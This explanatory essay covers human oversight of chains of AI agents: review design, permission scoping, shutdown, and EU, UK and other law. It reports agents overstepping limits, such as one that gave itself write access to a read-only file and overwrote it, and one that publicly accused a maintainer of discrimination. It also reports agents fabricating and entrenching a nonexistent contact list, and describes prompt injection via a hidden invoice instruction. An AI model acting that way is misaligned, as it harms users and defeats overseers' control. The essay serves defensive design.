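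In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents treated as evidence that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using different models did not prevent the error, because they all relied on the same record.

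The obvious precaution is *blind review*, in which each reviewer commits to an answer before seeing anyone else's. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) calculates how much this could help. In the model, one agent proposes a decision and three others review it. Each agent is right 90% of the time when it judges alone, and there is a 10% chance that all four share the same error or success. Reviewers who see the proposal first copy it 80% of the time.

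| | Blind review | Exposed review |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decisions that are wrong | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Proposals that all reviewers approve | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong proposals that all reviewers approve | 10.1% | 59.6% |

The last row matters most for human oversight. If the insurer sent people only the cases on which agents disagreed, those people would see about 90% of wrong proposals under blind review and 40% under exposed review. Exposed review would also produce fewer disagreements overall, so a manager might think the agents had improved.

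These results follow from the assumed copying rate, and real agents may copy less. Blind review also does not prevent mistakes that agents share from the start. With only two agents, shared errors and copying can produce the same voting record, so the insurer should store each agent's first answer and note what the agent had seen before giving it.

Wang also asks where to put people on a limited budget, assuming that a person is right 80% of the time, an agent is right 90% of the time, and a person costs four times as much as an agent. If the agents' errors are independent, the most accurate affordable arrangement has seven agents and no people. If the agents always share their errors, the most accurate one has a person propose the decision, an agent review it blind, and a second person settle any disagreement. People improve the second arrangement, despite being less accurate than the agents,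 because their errors differ from the agents' errors.

That advantage depends on Wang's assumption that people make mistakes independently of the agents. An insurance reviewer who reads the agents' finding before the policyholder's form loses some of that independence, which is another reason to show the form first.

### Tiered oversight in medicine

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines several of these arrangements. It imitates how a hospital passes a difficult case from nurse to physician to specialist. One agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents to up to three tiers. Each assigned agent reports a level of risk, its confidence, its reasons and whether to escalate the case. A single request is enough to start an escalation, but the tier above can refuse the case and return it with comments. Under certain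 conditions, the agents call in a clinician.

The system outperformed the alternatives on four of five medical safety benchmarks. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, it scored 92.0%. Five agents using the same model scored 85.2% by voting, below the 90.8% the model scored alone.

The lowest tier mattered most. Removing its agents reduced safety more than removing those above, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere. The screening formula suggests that this is because later tiers can't correct a case that never reaches them. An organisation that puts a cheap model at the front and keeps the expensive one for difficult cases may therefore be saving money at the tier where a stronger model would help most.

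Agents were more confident, on average, when they asked for a human. When an agent was more than 90% confident and still asked for one, it had usually rated the risk as high or critical. High risk is a better trigger for escalation than doubt. An assessment agent that asked for a person whenever a customer stood to lose a whole claim would have escalated the water-damage refusal, however sure it was about the pipe. But the agent still rates the risk, so a serious case that it rates as minor will not reach anyone.

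The evidence about the clinicians' contribution is thin. Six doctors reviewed how the system handled 20 triage scenarios. They agreed moderately on whether each case had needed human oversight (0.61, where 1 is perfect reliability), but poorly on whether the output was appropriate (0.26) and not at all on how safely the system had handled the risks (−0.10). Their feedback raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, which would be a gain of four scenarios out of 20. The triage benchmark also scores whether a choice fits a specified ethical attitude, such as fairness or aversion to risk, so these percentages don't measure how often the treatment was correct.

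### Does adding a person make decisions better?

Other studies of people working with AI are less encouraging. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was the stronger judge, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

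In a typical experiment of this kind, a person sees the AI's advice on every case and has the final say. The average does not apply directly to a reviewer who sees only suspicious cases, but it does show that the insurer's calculation is incomplete, because it includes the errors that reviewers stop but not the ones they introduce. If reviewers wrongly overturned 5% of the sound claims they saw, they would stop about 14 errors a day and create five with the assumed screener. If the screener had the blind spot, they would stop about six and still create five, which would hardly justify two salaries on accuracy alone.

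Tsamados and colleagues would change the person's role instead of removing it. They describe supervision as "negative control", in which a person corrects the system when something goes wrong. They argue that this becomes less adequate as systems process more than anyone can follow and behave in ways nobody can list in advance. They prefer to treat control as something people and machines produce together, working as a team and reassigning tasks as circumstances change. The team members need a shared understanding of the work and of each other's limits, two-way communication, commitments that make their behaviour predictable, and conventions built up over time.

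By this standard, a reviewer who only receives flagged claims is not part of a team. The screener would have to report why it flagged a claim, and the reviewers' corrections would have to change what it flags next. That would be an improvement, but the larger proposal is still a hypothesis. *Human control of AI systems* cites a review of 76 studies of human–machine teams, conducted mainly in laboratories with simulations and computer games. It also notes that research on such teams has focused more on performance than on control.

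The opposing view is that a person who sees only what a machine selects has already handed the judgment to the machine. Davidovic's argument about agents that prepare data for commanders applies equally to agents that choose which cases a commander sees. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites Ekelhof's related point that operators have to trust their superiors and their systems, but trusting a process is not the same as exercising meaningful control over it.

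This objection is right about the claims that the screener passes. No person has judged them, and a low error rate doesn't change that. The objection is weaker where a person wrote the rule that selects the cases, or regularly reads a random sample of what the screener passed and can change its threshold. That person exercises judgment, though over the screener rather than each claim. This can be enough if the purpose of oversight is to reduce errors, but not if it is to have a person consider each refused customer's case.

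For the insurer, this favours a screener for payments and keeping the fixed rule for refusals. Reviewers would still read all 120 refusals and, at the 75% catch rate, stop nine of the 12 wrongful ones. The screener would flag about 94 payments a day at the assumed rates. If reviewers read flagged payments in the 30 places that the plan reserved for mismatches, they would stop about two more errors. The remaining 30 places would go to a random sample of payments that the screener had passed.

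In total, the insurer stops 11 errors a day, three fewer than if the screener chose every case for review. But if the screener couldn't detect 12 of the errors, the insurer would still stop at least nine a day, compared with six if the screener chose every case. Stopping three fewer errors when the screener works well is reasonable while nobody knows how many it can't detect. After several months of random samples, the director can estimate that number and decide whether the screener should choose more of the cases that reviewers check.

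The plan leaves no spare time, so the director also has to decide in advance what happens on a busy day. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. At the insurer, reviewers could leave the flagged payments until the next morning, but the screener should not start releasing refusals that nobody has read.

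## Making a human's limits and stop orders reach every agent

The director can forbid the screener to send refusal letters that nobody has read, but an agent that misreads or ignores the instruction can still send one if it has access to the mail system. To enforce a limit, the insurer has to restrict what each agent is able to do.

### How often users report that agents overstep

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in ways its user did not expect, and found 6,623 such failures. In 13.0% of them the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected procedure, such as a plan the user had approved. Another 15.7% concerned the limits of the agent's authority, though this includes some complaints that agents asked for permission too often. Only 0.6% involved agents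 that started sub-agents without approval or gave them too much power.

These are shares of complaints, not of tasks, so they don't show how often agents ignore their limits. People tend to post about unusual or frustrating events, and most of the largest communities in the sample discuss coding. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures they had met most often differed from those Reddit users reported most. The figure for sub-agents may be low partly because people miss these failures, which the survey participants rated as relatively serious and hard to notice.

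*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a separate collection of 695 incidents, classifies 261 as boundary violations. In one, a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up the project's maintainer and published a post accusing them of discrimination.

Mittal and colleagues asked users what they would change after an agent failure. Users who had experienced the failure most often said they would change the agent's instructions, while those who had only imagined it were more likely to suggest changing its permissions. Changing the instructions is quicker, but the agent may ignore the new ones as it ignored the old ones.

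Permissions can fail too. In a scenario that Mittal and colleagues based on users' reports, an agent had permission to edit files in only one folder. Its user told it that a configuration file elsewhere was read-only, but the agent ran a command that gave itself write access to the file and then overwrote it. A permission that the agent can change restrains it no better than an instruction, so software outside the agent's control has to enforce the permission.

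### Passing on part of a permission

Enforcing limits and stop orders starts with identifying each agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that every running agent, including each copy of the same agent, have its own identity linked to a named person who answers for it. If the insurer's five agents shared a login, the payment system could not tell which of them had sent a request, and nobody could withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the other four.

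Each agent should then receive only the part of the authority above it that its own task requires. Suppose *P₀* is everything the director allows, and *R₁* to *Rₙ* are the restrictions added at each handoff. The last agent may do only what all of them permit:

Pₙ = P₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Another restriction can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so an agent far down the chain cannot exceed the director's limits, whatever the agents above ask of it. Suppose a reviewer has corrected the water-damage claim and the insurer owes $3,200. The permissions might look like this, with invented figures:

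| Agent | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Assign work on today's water-damage claims, including payments of up to $5,000 |
| Extraction | Read this claim's form, photographs and invoice |
| Assessment | Read this claim's form, the extracted facts and the policy |
| Summary | Read the finding on this claim and write a summary |
| Payment | Pay $3,200 on this claim to the policyholder's registered account within 15 minutes |

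Tomašev and colleagues suggest implementing this with a digital token to which each holder can add restrictions before passing it on. They also propose separate rules about which permissions an agent may grant. Such a rule could let the orchestrator assign a payment without being able to make one. Without it, the orchestrator, which handles every claim, would hold all the powers of the agents below it.

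Common tools supported little of this when Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software, gave an agent either full use of a tool or none. A company that wanted an agent to read a database but not change it had to add that restriction itself.

Software also has to check permissions again whenever an agent uses them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent that may spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through a negotiation that takes several days, the buyer notices the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

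At the insurer, the payment system should look up the director's current cap before each payment. If the director lowers the cap to $3,000 at noon, the payment agent immediately loses its permission to pay $3,200, even if no agent has been notified of the change.

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its decisions correct. The original water-damage refusal wouldn't have broken any of the limits in the table.

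### The confused deputy

An agent can also cause harm by using its own legitimate permission on behalf of someone who lacks that permission. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote them. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*.

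Suppose a fraudster hides a sentence in a plumber's invoice that tells any AI system reading it to send $4,000 to a new account. The extraction agent cannot make payments, but it passes the sentence to the payment agent as an instruction. If the payment agent complies, the fraudster has used its authority to make payments without breaking into any system. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly vulnerable to this, because developers generally don't train them to question whether a prompt's sender has the authority to give orders. In some systems, an agent can also get around its own limits by starting a new agent with the permission it lacks.

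Verifying the sender does not solve the problem, because the request did come from the extraction agent, a legitimate part of the chain that had no right to order a payment. A statement that a reviewer has approved the payment is not proof either, because agents' summaries sometimes contain approvals that nobody gave.

The payment system should therefore ignore any statement of approval in a message and check the insurer's own records. It should pay only if they contain a valid authorisation for this amount, claim and account, and if the payment agent's permission still covers the payment. The fraudster's request fails because no record authorises a payment to the new account. Ordinary software should do this check, since a fraudster could try to deceive a language model judging whether requests look legitimate.

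The check would not stop a fraudster who inflated the invoice, because the payment would be properly authorised if the assessment agent accepted the false amount.

### Contracts between agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent make a contract with any agent it delegates to. The contract states the required result, how the delegating agent will verify it, how often the other agent must report, and what happens if it fails. Under a rule they call "contract-first decomposition", an agent can delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent divides the task until each part can be verified.

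This works for finding the total on an invoice, but less well for deciding whether a leak was gradual. An agent can divide that question into how long the pipe dripped and whether it burst, but someone still has to judge what the policy means by "gradual". Tomašev and colleagues allow the delegating agent to assign some parts to people. A designer could use the rule to find where human judgment is needed by looking for parts that cannot be reduced to a check.

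Monitoring is harder when an agent delegates work it received from another agent. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, A may have no access to C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report, for example that C completed its task with a quality score of 0.87. A then monitors how well B checks C, and an independent body can certify B's methods.

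The signature proves that B made the report and that nobody has altered it, but the report may still be wrong. If the orchestrator had checked the extraction agent's entry only for completeness, it could have signed a favourable report on "dripping pipe". A person at the top of a long chain would be reading a report about other reports. Signed reports are therefore more useful for finding out later who vouched for a mistake than for catching it in time.

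Responsibility follows the same path. B answers to A for everything it took on, including C's part, even if C made the mistake. Among agents that belong to one company, this mainly determines which agent must check and repair the work, because an agent cannot pay damages. Which person or company has to pay is a legal question.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues add a *liability firebreak*, a point at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Since an agent cannot pay for a loss, the insurer should require it to stop and ask. For instance, the orchestrator would have to ask the director before hiring another company's agent to estimate repair costs.

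Tomašev and colleagues did not test the framework. Much of it, including competitive bids and deposits that an agent forfeits if it fails, is meant for markets where agents have different owners. An insurer that runs all five agents has little use for those parts but can still adopt the narrower permissions and the rule about when to stop.

### How long a stop takes to arrive

Stopping the orchestrator may not stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend *recursive shutdown*, in which the orchestrator passes the stop to its sub-agents so that none of them keeps running unsupervised. This fails if the orchestrator has crashed. As a backup, each agent should have a time limit after which it shuts down by itself. Reid and colleagues also suggest caps on how many sub-agents can run at once and how many resources they can use, which limit the harm from any that keep running.

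The most dependable stop doesn't require the agents to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues recommend cancelling permissions along the whole chain as soon as someone detects suspicious behaviour. A payment agent might then keep running, but the payment system would reject its requests.

Any stop order takes time to arrive. A reviewer who spots a problem may first have to find someone with the authority to act, and some agents read new instructions only between tasks. The insurer pays about 880 claims a day. If it makes those payments over seven hours, that is about 125 an hour, so a stop order that takes ten minutes to arrive lets about 21 more payments through.

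The insurer can avoid this by *staging* payments. The payment agent prepares each one, and ordinary software releases the money an hour later. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents forget to deduct the excess, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, so that every payment is too high. The number of overpayments that leave the insurer is:

overpayments = 125 × (time to notice + time to stop − hold)

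All times are in hours, and a negative result means that none get through.

| Time to notice the fault | Time for the stop to arrive | Overpayments with no hold | Overpayments with a one-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 10 minutes | 21 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 83 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 271 | 146 |

The hold gives people an hour to both notice the fault and stop the payments. An hour's delay hardly matters to customers waiting for an insurance payment. But the stop has to reach the software that releases the money. If it reaches only the agents, the roughly 125 payments already waiting will still go out.

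After a stop, the insurer can *roll back* its files, restoring them to a state saved before the fault. Staged payments make this much easier, because the insurer can cancel those still waiting and process the claims again. It has to get back the payments already made from customers. Before restarting, it should also compare the restored files with the bank's records, because a payment that went out after the save would be missing from the files and the agents might make it again.

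Tomašev and colleagues would let the chain respond automatically when a failure is reversible, for example by giving the task to another agent. If an irreversible and important task fails, the chain should stop immediately or call in a person.

People also need to be able and willing to use the stop. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should have the authority to pause the work, withdraw an agent's tools, undo staged actions or switch to manual processing. At the insurer, switching everything to manual processing would leave two people with 1,000 claims a day, so a reviewer who is only fairly sure of a problem might hesitate to do it. A smaller stop, such as holding water-damage payments while the other agents continue, is easier to order on weak evidence.

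### A correction that did not last

In the AI Village experiment, agents spent four days looking for a contact list that OpenAI's o3 had invented. People could tell the agents they were wrong, but they kept believing it existed. AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that the four agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. They ran for two hours a day and kept their own memories between sessions.

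The empty file that a Claude agent had created seemed to contradict people's corrections, and the agents tended to accept such apparent facts and save them to memory. According to AI Digest's timeline of the experiment, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. Another Claude agent then tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced one containing only the agents themselves and the helpdesk. By acting on the false belief, the agents kept creating files that appeared to support it.

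Accounts differ slightly on how the search ended. AI Digest writes that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, while Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in to end it. By then each agent had spent about eight hours searching, which was all of its running time over those four days.

AI Digest also describes the opposite problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the other agents a picture it had made for the event, and they ignored it. AI Digest had not worked out why only some information entered the agents' shared memory. Someone who corrects agents in a chat therefore cannot assume that the agents will remember the correction, even if they acknowledge it.

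Removing the agent that made the mistake isn't enough either. The Village eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. AI Digest's *o3*, a page on the agent's history, gives its last day as 30 November 2025, more than five months after the event. But the ban alone would not have deleted what other agents had saved because of o3.

These were mid-2025 models, and a single case cannot show how common the problem is. But people now have more to keep track of. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a Village of 27 agents running eight hours a day, which makes 216 hours of agent activity a day, compared with eight when the agents were looking for the list.

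Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence, which would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. The insurer needs similar labels so that corrections reach every copy of an error. If a reviewer changes "dripping pipe" only in the summary, the phrase may remain in the extraction agent's entry, the assessment agent's notes and the customer's permanent history, where an agent could find it during the next claim. The reviewer should instead correct the extraction agent's entry. Software can then mark everything based on that entry as invalid, remove it from the agents' memories and rerun the later steps.

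### What a person can see and stop in three settings

So far the insurer has controlled every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from two settings in which it would not.

| Setting | What a person can see | What a person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | All the agents' records, if the organisation keeps them | Every agent |
| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Their own agents' records, and whatever the rules require others to share | Their own agents, and others only as the rules allow |
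| Open environment with no common rules | Their own agents' records, and what strangers' agents send them | Only their own agents |

An organisation that governs every agent can implement all the measures described above itself. If it cannot trace an error or stop an agent, it can change its own system.

Suppose instead that the insurer's agent books repairs with a building firm's agent under a standing agreement. If the director stops the insurer's agents after a mistaken booking, the builder may already have ordered materials. The insurer cannot cancel that order by itself, and people and courts will settle any dispute more slowly than agents act. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before a deal, and that the deal take effect only after a cooling-off period. This period serves the same purpose as the hold on payments, but both companies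 have to agree to it in advance.

Limits can also change meaning between organisations. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent that orders 18 units of coffee for 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. A director's limit on quantity or dates would prevent this only if both companies defined the terms the same way.

In an open environment, the insurer may not know who owns the other agent, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile. They cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading the site. If another agent picks up such an instruction and passes it on, the insurer cannot stop it.

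Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate there. An organisation can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or it can let the agent do more and rely on voluntary standards for identifying other agents and checking their claims. Most of these standards are immature, but payment companies have begun to build some of the infrastructure. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder, but it doesn't give the shop any power to stop the agent.

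Outside agents can also enter an organisation's system without the organisation deciding to add them, which makes oversight harder. The insurer's own chain has five agents under one director, but a policyholder might use an AI browser to file a claim, and a plumber might use an agent to write the invoice. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers then includes an agent the company doesn't govern. The insurer cannot see or stop those agents, but it can treat everything they send as evidence about a claim and never as an instruction.

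## What the law requires and who answers for the outcome

The insurer can limit what its agents do and still have nobody accountable when they wrongly refuse a customer. Several laws now require a person to be involved in such decisions, but their drafters mostly had a single system in mind rather than a chain of them.

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Outside regulated products, these are systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits or pricing life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not on the list, so the article probably wouldn't apply to the invented insurer. It would apply to a welfare agency that used five similar agents to decide disability benefits. The insurer can still use the article as a checklist, because few laws describe in such detail what an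 overseer should be able to do.

The Act gives most of these duties to the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds a chain for its own use is both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider can build it in or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises Article 26 as requiring the deployer to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

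For a chain, the oversight requirements depend on what counts as "the system". The Act defines an AI system partly as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which fits both the extraction agent alone and all five agents together. If the chain is one system, its output is the letter, but if each agent is a system, "dripping pipe" is also an output that a person must be able to interpret and override.

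The article lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What that means when an orchestrator delegates |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Know each agent's weaknesses and see its entries as well as the letter |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that several agents' agreement may rest on one early entry |
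| Interpret the output correctly | Trace "gradual leak" back to what the policyholder wrote |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Correct the early entry and rerun the later agents |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Stop every sub-agent and hold the payments already waiting |

A provider could formally meet several of these duties without preventing the water-damage refusal. Looking for anomalies would not have helped, because "dripping pipe" looked like an ordinary entry. The duty about automation bias requires only awareness, but hiding the agents' finding until the reviewer has read the policyholder's form would probably reduce that bias more than a warning would. A reviewer who can stop the letter from going out can override the chain's final output, but the wrong entry stays in the customer's record unless the reviewer can correct that too.

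The article sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In a chain of agents, "separately" should also mean that the two people rely on separate evidence, because a second check of the same evidence adds little.

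### A later deadline and an unfinished standard

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that, after the amendments of July 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to give companies the necessary standards before the duties apply.

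These standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The committee originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, but has since divided the work. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, gives logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with all three still under development.

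The human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment in Germany from August until 7 October 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes reaction times, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where nobody can technically intervene in real time. It also lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. These topics matter for chains of AI agents, but none of the headings mentions agents, delegation or handoffs.

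The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), introduced a temporary rule that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must still review a published standard before that standard can create the legal presumption.

The logging draft has a gap that matters for responsibility. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes traceability under the Act as the ability to verify from the logs that the system matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. The insurer's chain could pass that test and still refuse the water-damage claim, because every agent was working as designed. Explaining the refusal also requires a record of how one entry led to the next.

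### What counts as an intervention point

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the drafters of Article 14 had a fairly bounded system in mind. In a chain of agents, the individual intermediate outputs may never be seen by a person. They find no accepted specification of a "meaningful intervention point" for such chains, and no validated method for judging whether oversight still matches the risk from one agent to the next.

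Without a definition of "intervention point", a company could apply the term to almost any button. The insurer could base a definition on its reruns. A checkpoint would be an intervention point for an agent's output if the person there can see the evidence behind the output, change the output, and have the change take effect before anything irreversible happens. By this test, the original sign-off was an intervention point for the letter but not for the extraction agent's entry.

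It is also unclear whether a person must act before each decision. Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as leaving this to the provider's risk assessment, except for biometric identification, but argue that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk. They leave open whether the article permits audit-based oversight or legislators would have to amend it. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents and described its views on them as "only preliminary".

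Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission checks, which block forbidden actions, from authority, which means that the right person makes an informed judgment about a consequential action before it happens. They want a record of each judgment, including the information the person received and the reasons they gave, because a design document cannot prove that anyone oversaw the system in use. This is a good reason to keep such records, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading it can still leave a complete set of approvals, each with a plausible reason copied from the summary.

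They also propose that holding one action should suspend only the steps that depend on it. At the insurer, holding a refusal would stop the letter while the other claims went ahead. Because a hold would disrupt less work, reviewers would have less reason to hesitate before using one.

### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

The GDPR already binds companies that handle Europeans' insurance claims. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that affect people significantly, and refusing to pay a claim very likely qualifies. A company can avoid this restriction by having a person decide, but Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

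The insurer's original reviewer saw only the summary, so they could not consider all the relevant data. A court might therefore treat the water-damage refusal as solely automated despite the signature. Under the new plan, the reviewer reads the policyholder's form and can hold the letter. If the review is genuine, that should be enough for the decision not to count as solely automated.

The agents would still pay most claims without human involvement. Article 22 allows this if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. If the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision, for example if the agents paid too little. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an upstream score can itself be the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice also held that people affected by such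 decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, which an insurer would struggle to give if it could produce only the final summary.

Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on AI agents in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the guidance confirms that the organisation deploying an agent remains responsible for how it handles personal data, however autonomously the agent works. The guidance also adopts a "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects people.

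Each of the insurer's agents might satisfy this rule on its own. The extraction agent reads outsiders' invoices but cannot pay anyone, and the payment agent sends money but does not read the invoices. But the chain as a whole has all three features, so a company that checks its agents one at a time could miss the risk the rule is meant to limit.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The provisions, which have applied since February 2026, also relax the law. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the customer and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so British law would treat an injury claim differently from a claim for a burst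 pipe.

When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, a British company must consider how far the decision relied on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This requirement helps with credit scores, which evaluate a person, but not with "dripping pipe", which describes the plumbing. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and could use that power to address chains of agents. Neither the British nor the EU test specifies how early in a chain a human must become involved.

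### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, deals more directly with this problem. Nannini and colleagues call it the first national governance framework specifically for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment and to divide responsibility among decision makers, product teams, security staff and users. It also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks that the oversight still works. The advice is useful to a chain's designer, but it is voluntary, and each organisation chooses its own checkpoints.

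In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It promotes industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Nannini and colleagues report that NIST recognised that real-time human oversight becomes impractical when agents run for a long time. Identity standards would help an investigator establish which agent acted, but not who should have reviewed the action.

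| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about the person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Is the involvement more than a token? |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding | Is the involvement in taking the decision meaningful? |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Can the person understand, override and stop the system? |
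| prEN 18229-3 | Draft of a voluntary standard | How should a provider meet Article 14? |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Who approves significant actions, and who is accountable? |
| NIST initiative | Standards work that imposes no duties | No requirement for a human reviewer |

### Green's case against oversight rules

In a 2022 paper, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot provide this oversight reliably, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and sometimes override its good advice. He also argued that the policies can do harm. They let an agency justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it, and they shift blame for failures from the officials and vendors who chose the system to frontline staff.

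In the insurer's original chain, for example, the statement that "a person signs every refusal" would have reassured a regulator, even though reviewers who saw only the summary missed most of the wrongful refusals.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

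There is still a good case for keeping oversight rules, partly because people's performance depends on their working conditions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a better screen more than halved the share of unsafe requests that volunteers approved. Such results support rules about what reviewers must receive. The rules also give a refused customer, who might otherwise be able to appeal only to the same software, a right to reach a person, and they give a reviewer grounds to insist on seeing the file.

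Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and risk management, so it does not present oversight as a substitute for a sound system. But Nannini and colleagues point out that most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. Green's objection is strongest where providers assess themselves, because a provider could overestimate its reviewers without anyone outside the company checking. It would be reasonable to require a private insurer to provide evidence that its reviewers catch errors, though a public vote on its software would be excessive.

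### How responsibility gets lost

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. A chain of agents adds more contributors. The contributors to the water-damage refusal include the company that trained the language model, the engineer who built the extraction agent, the director who approved the plan and the reviewer who signed. Each could truthfully say that somebody else's contribution was also necessary.

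Incomplete records make it harder to establish who answers for an outcome. Nannini and colleagues judged that LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, three common tools for building agents, all failed to produce records that met the AI Act's traceability requirement. The tools log steps to varying degrees, but an investigator also needs to know why an agent abandoned one plan for another, or which earlier result influenced a later choice. An agent's own account is too unreliable to fill these gaps.

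Responsibility can also fall outside the contracts. The Act calls for written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The provider cannot have such an agreement in place when an orchestrator finds a new tool or outside agent while running. Reid and colleagues add that some failures arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

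In these conditions, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

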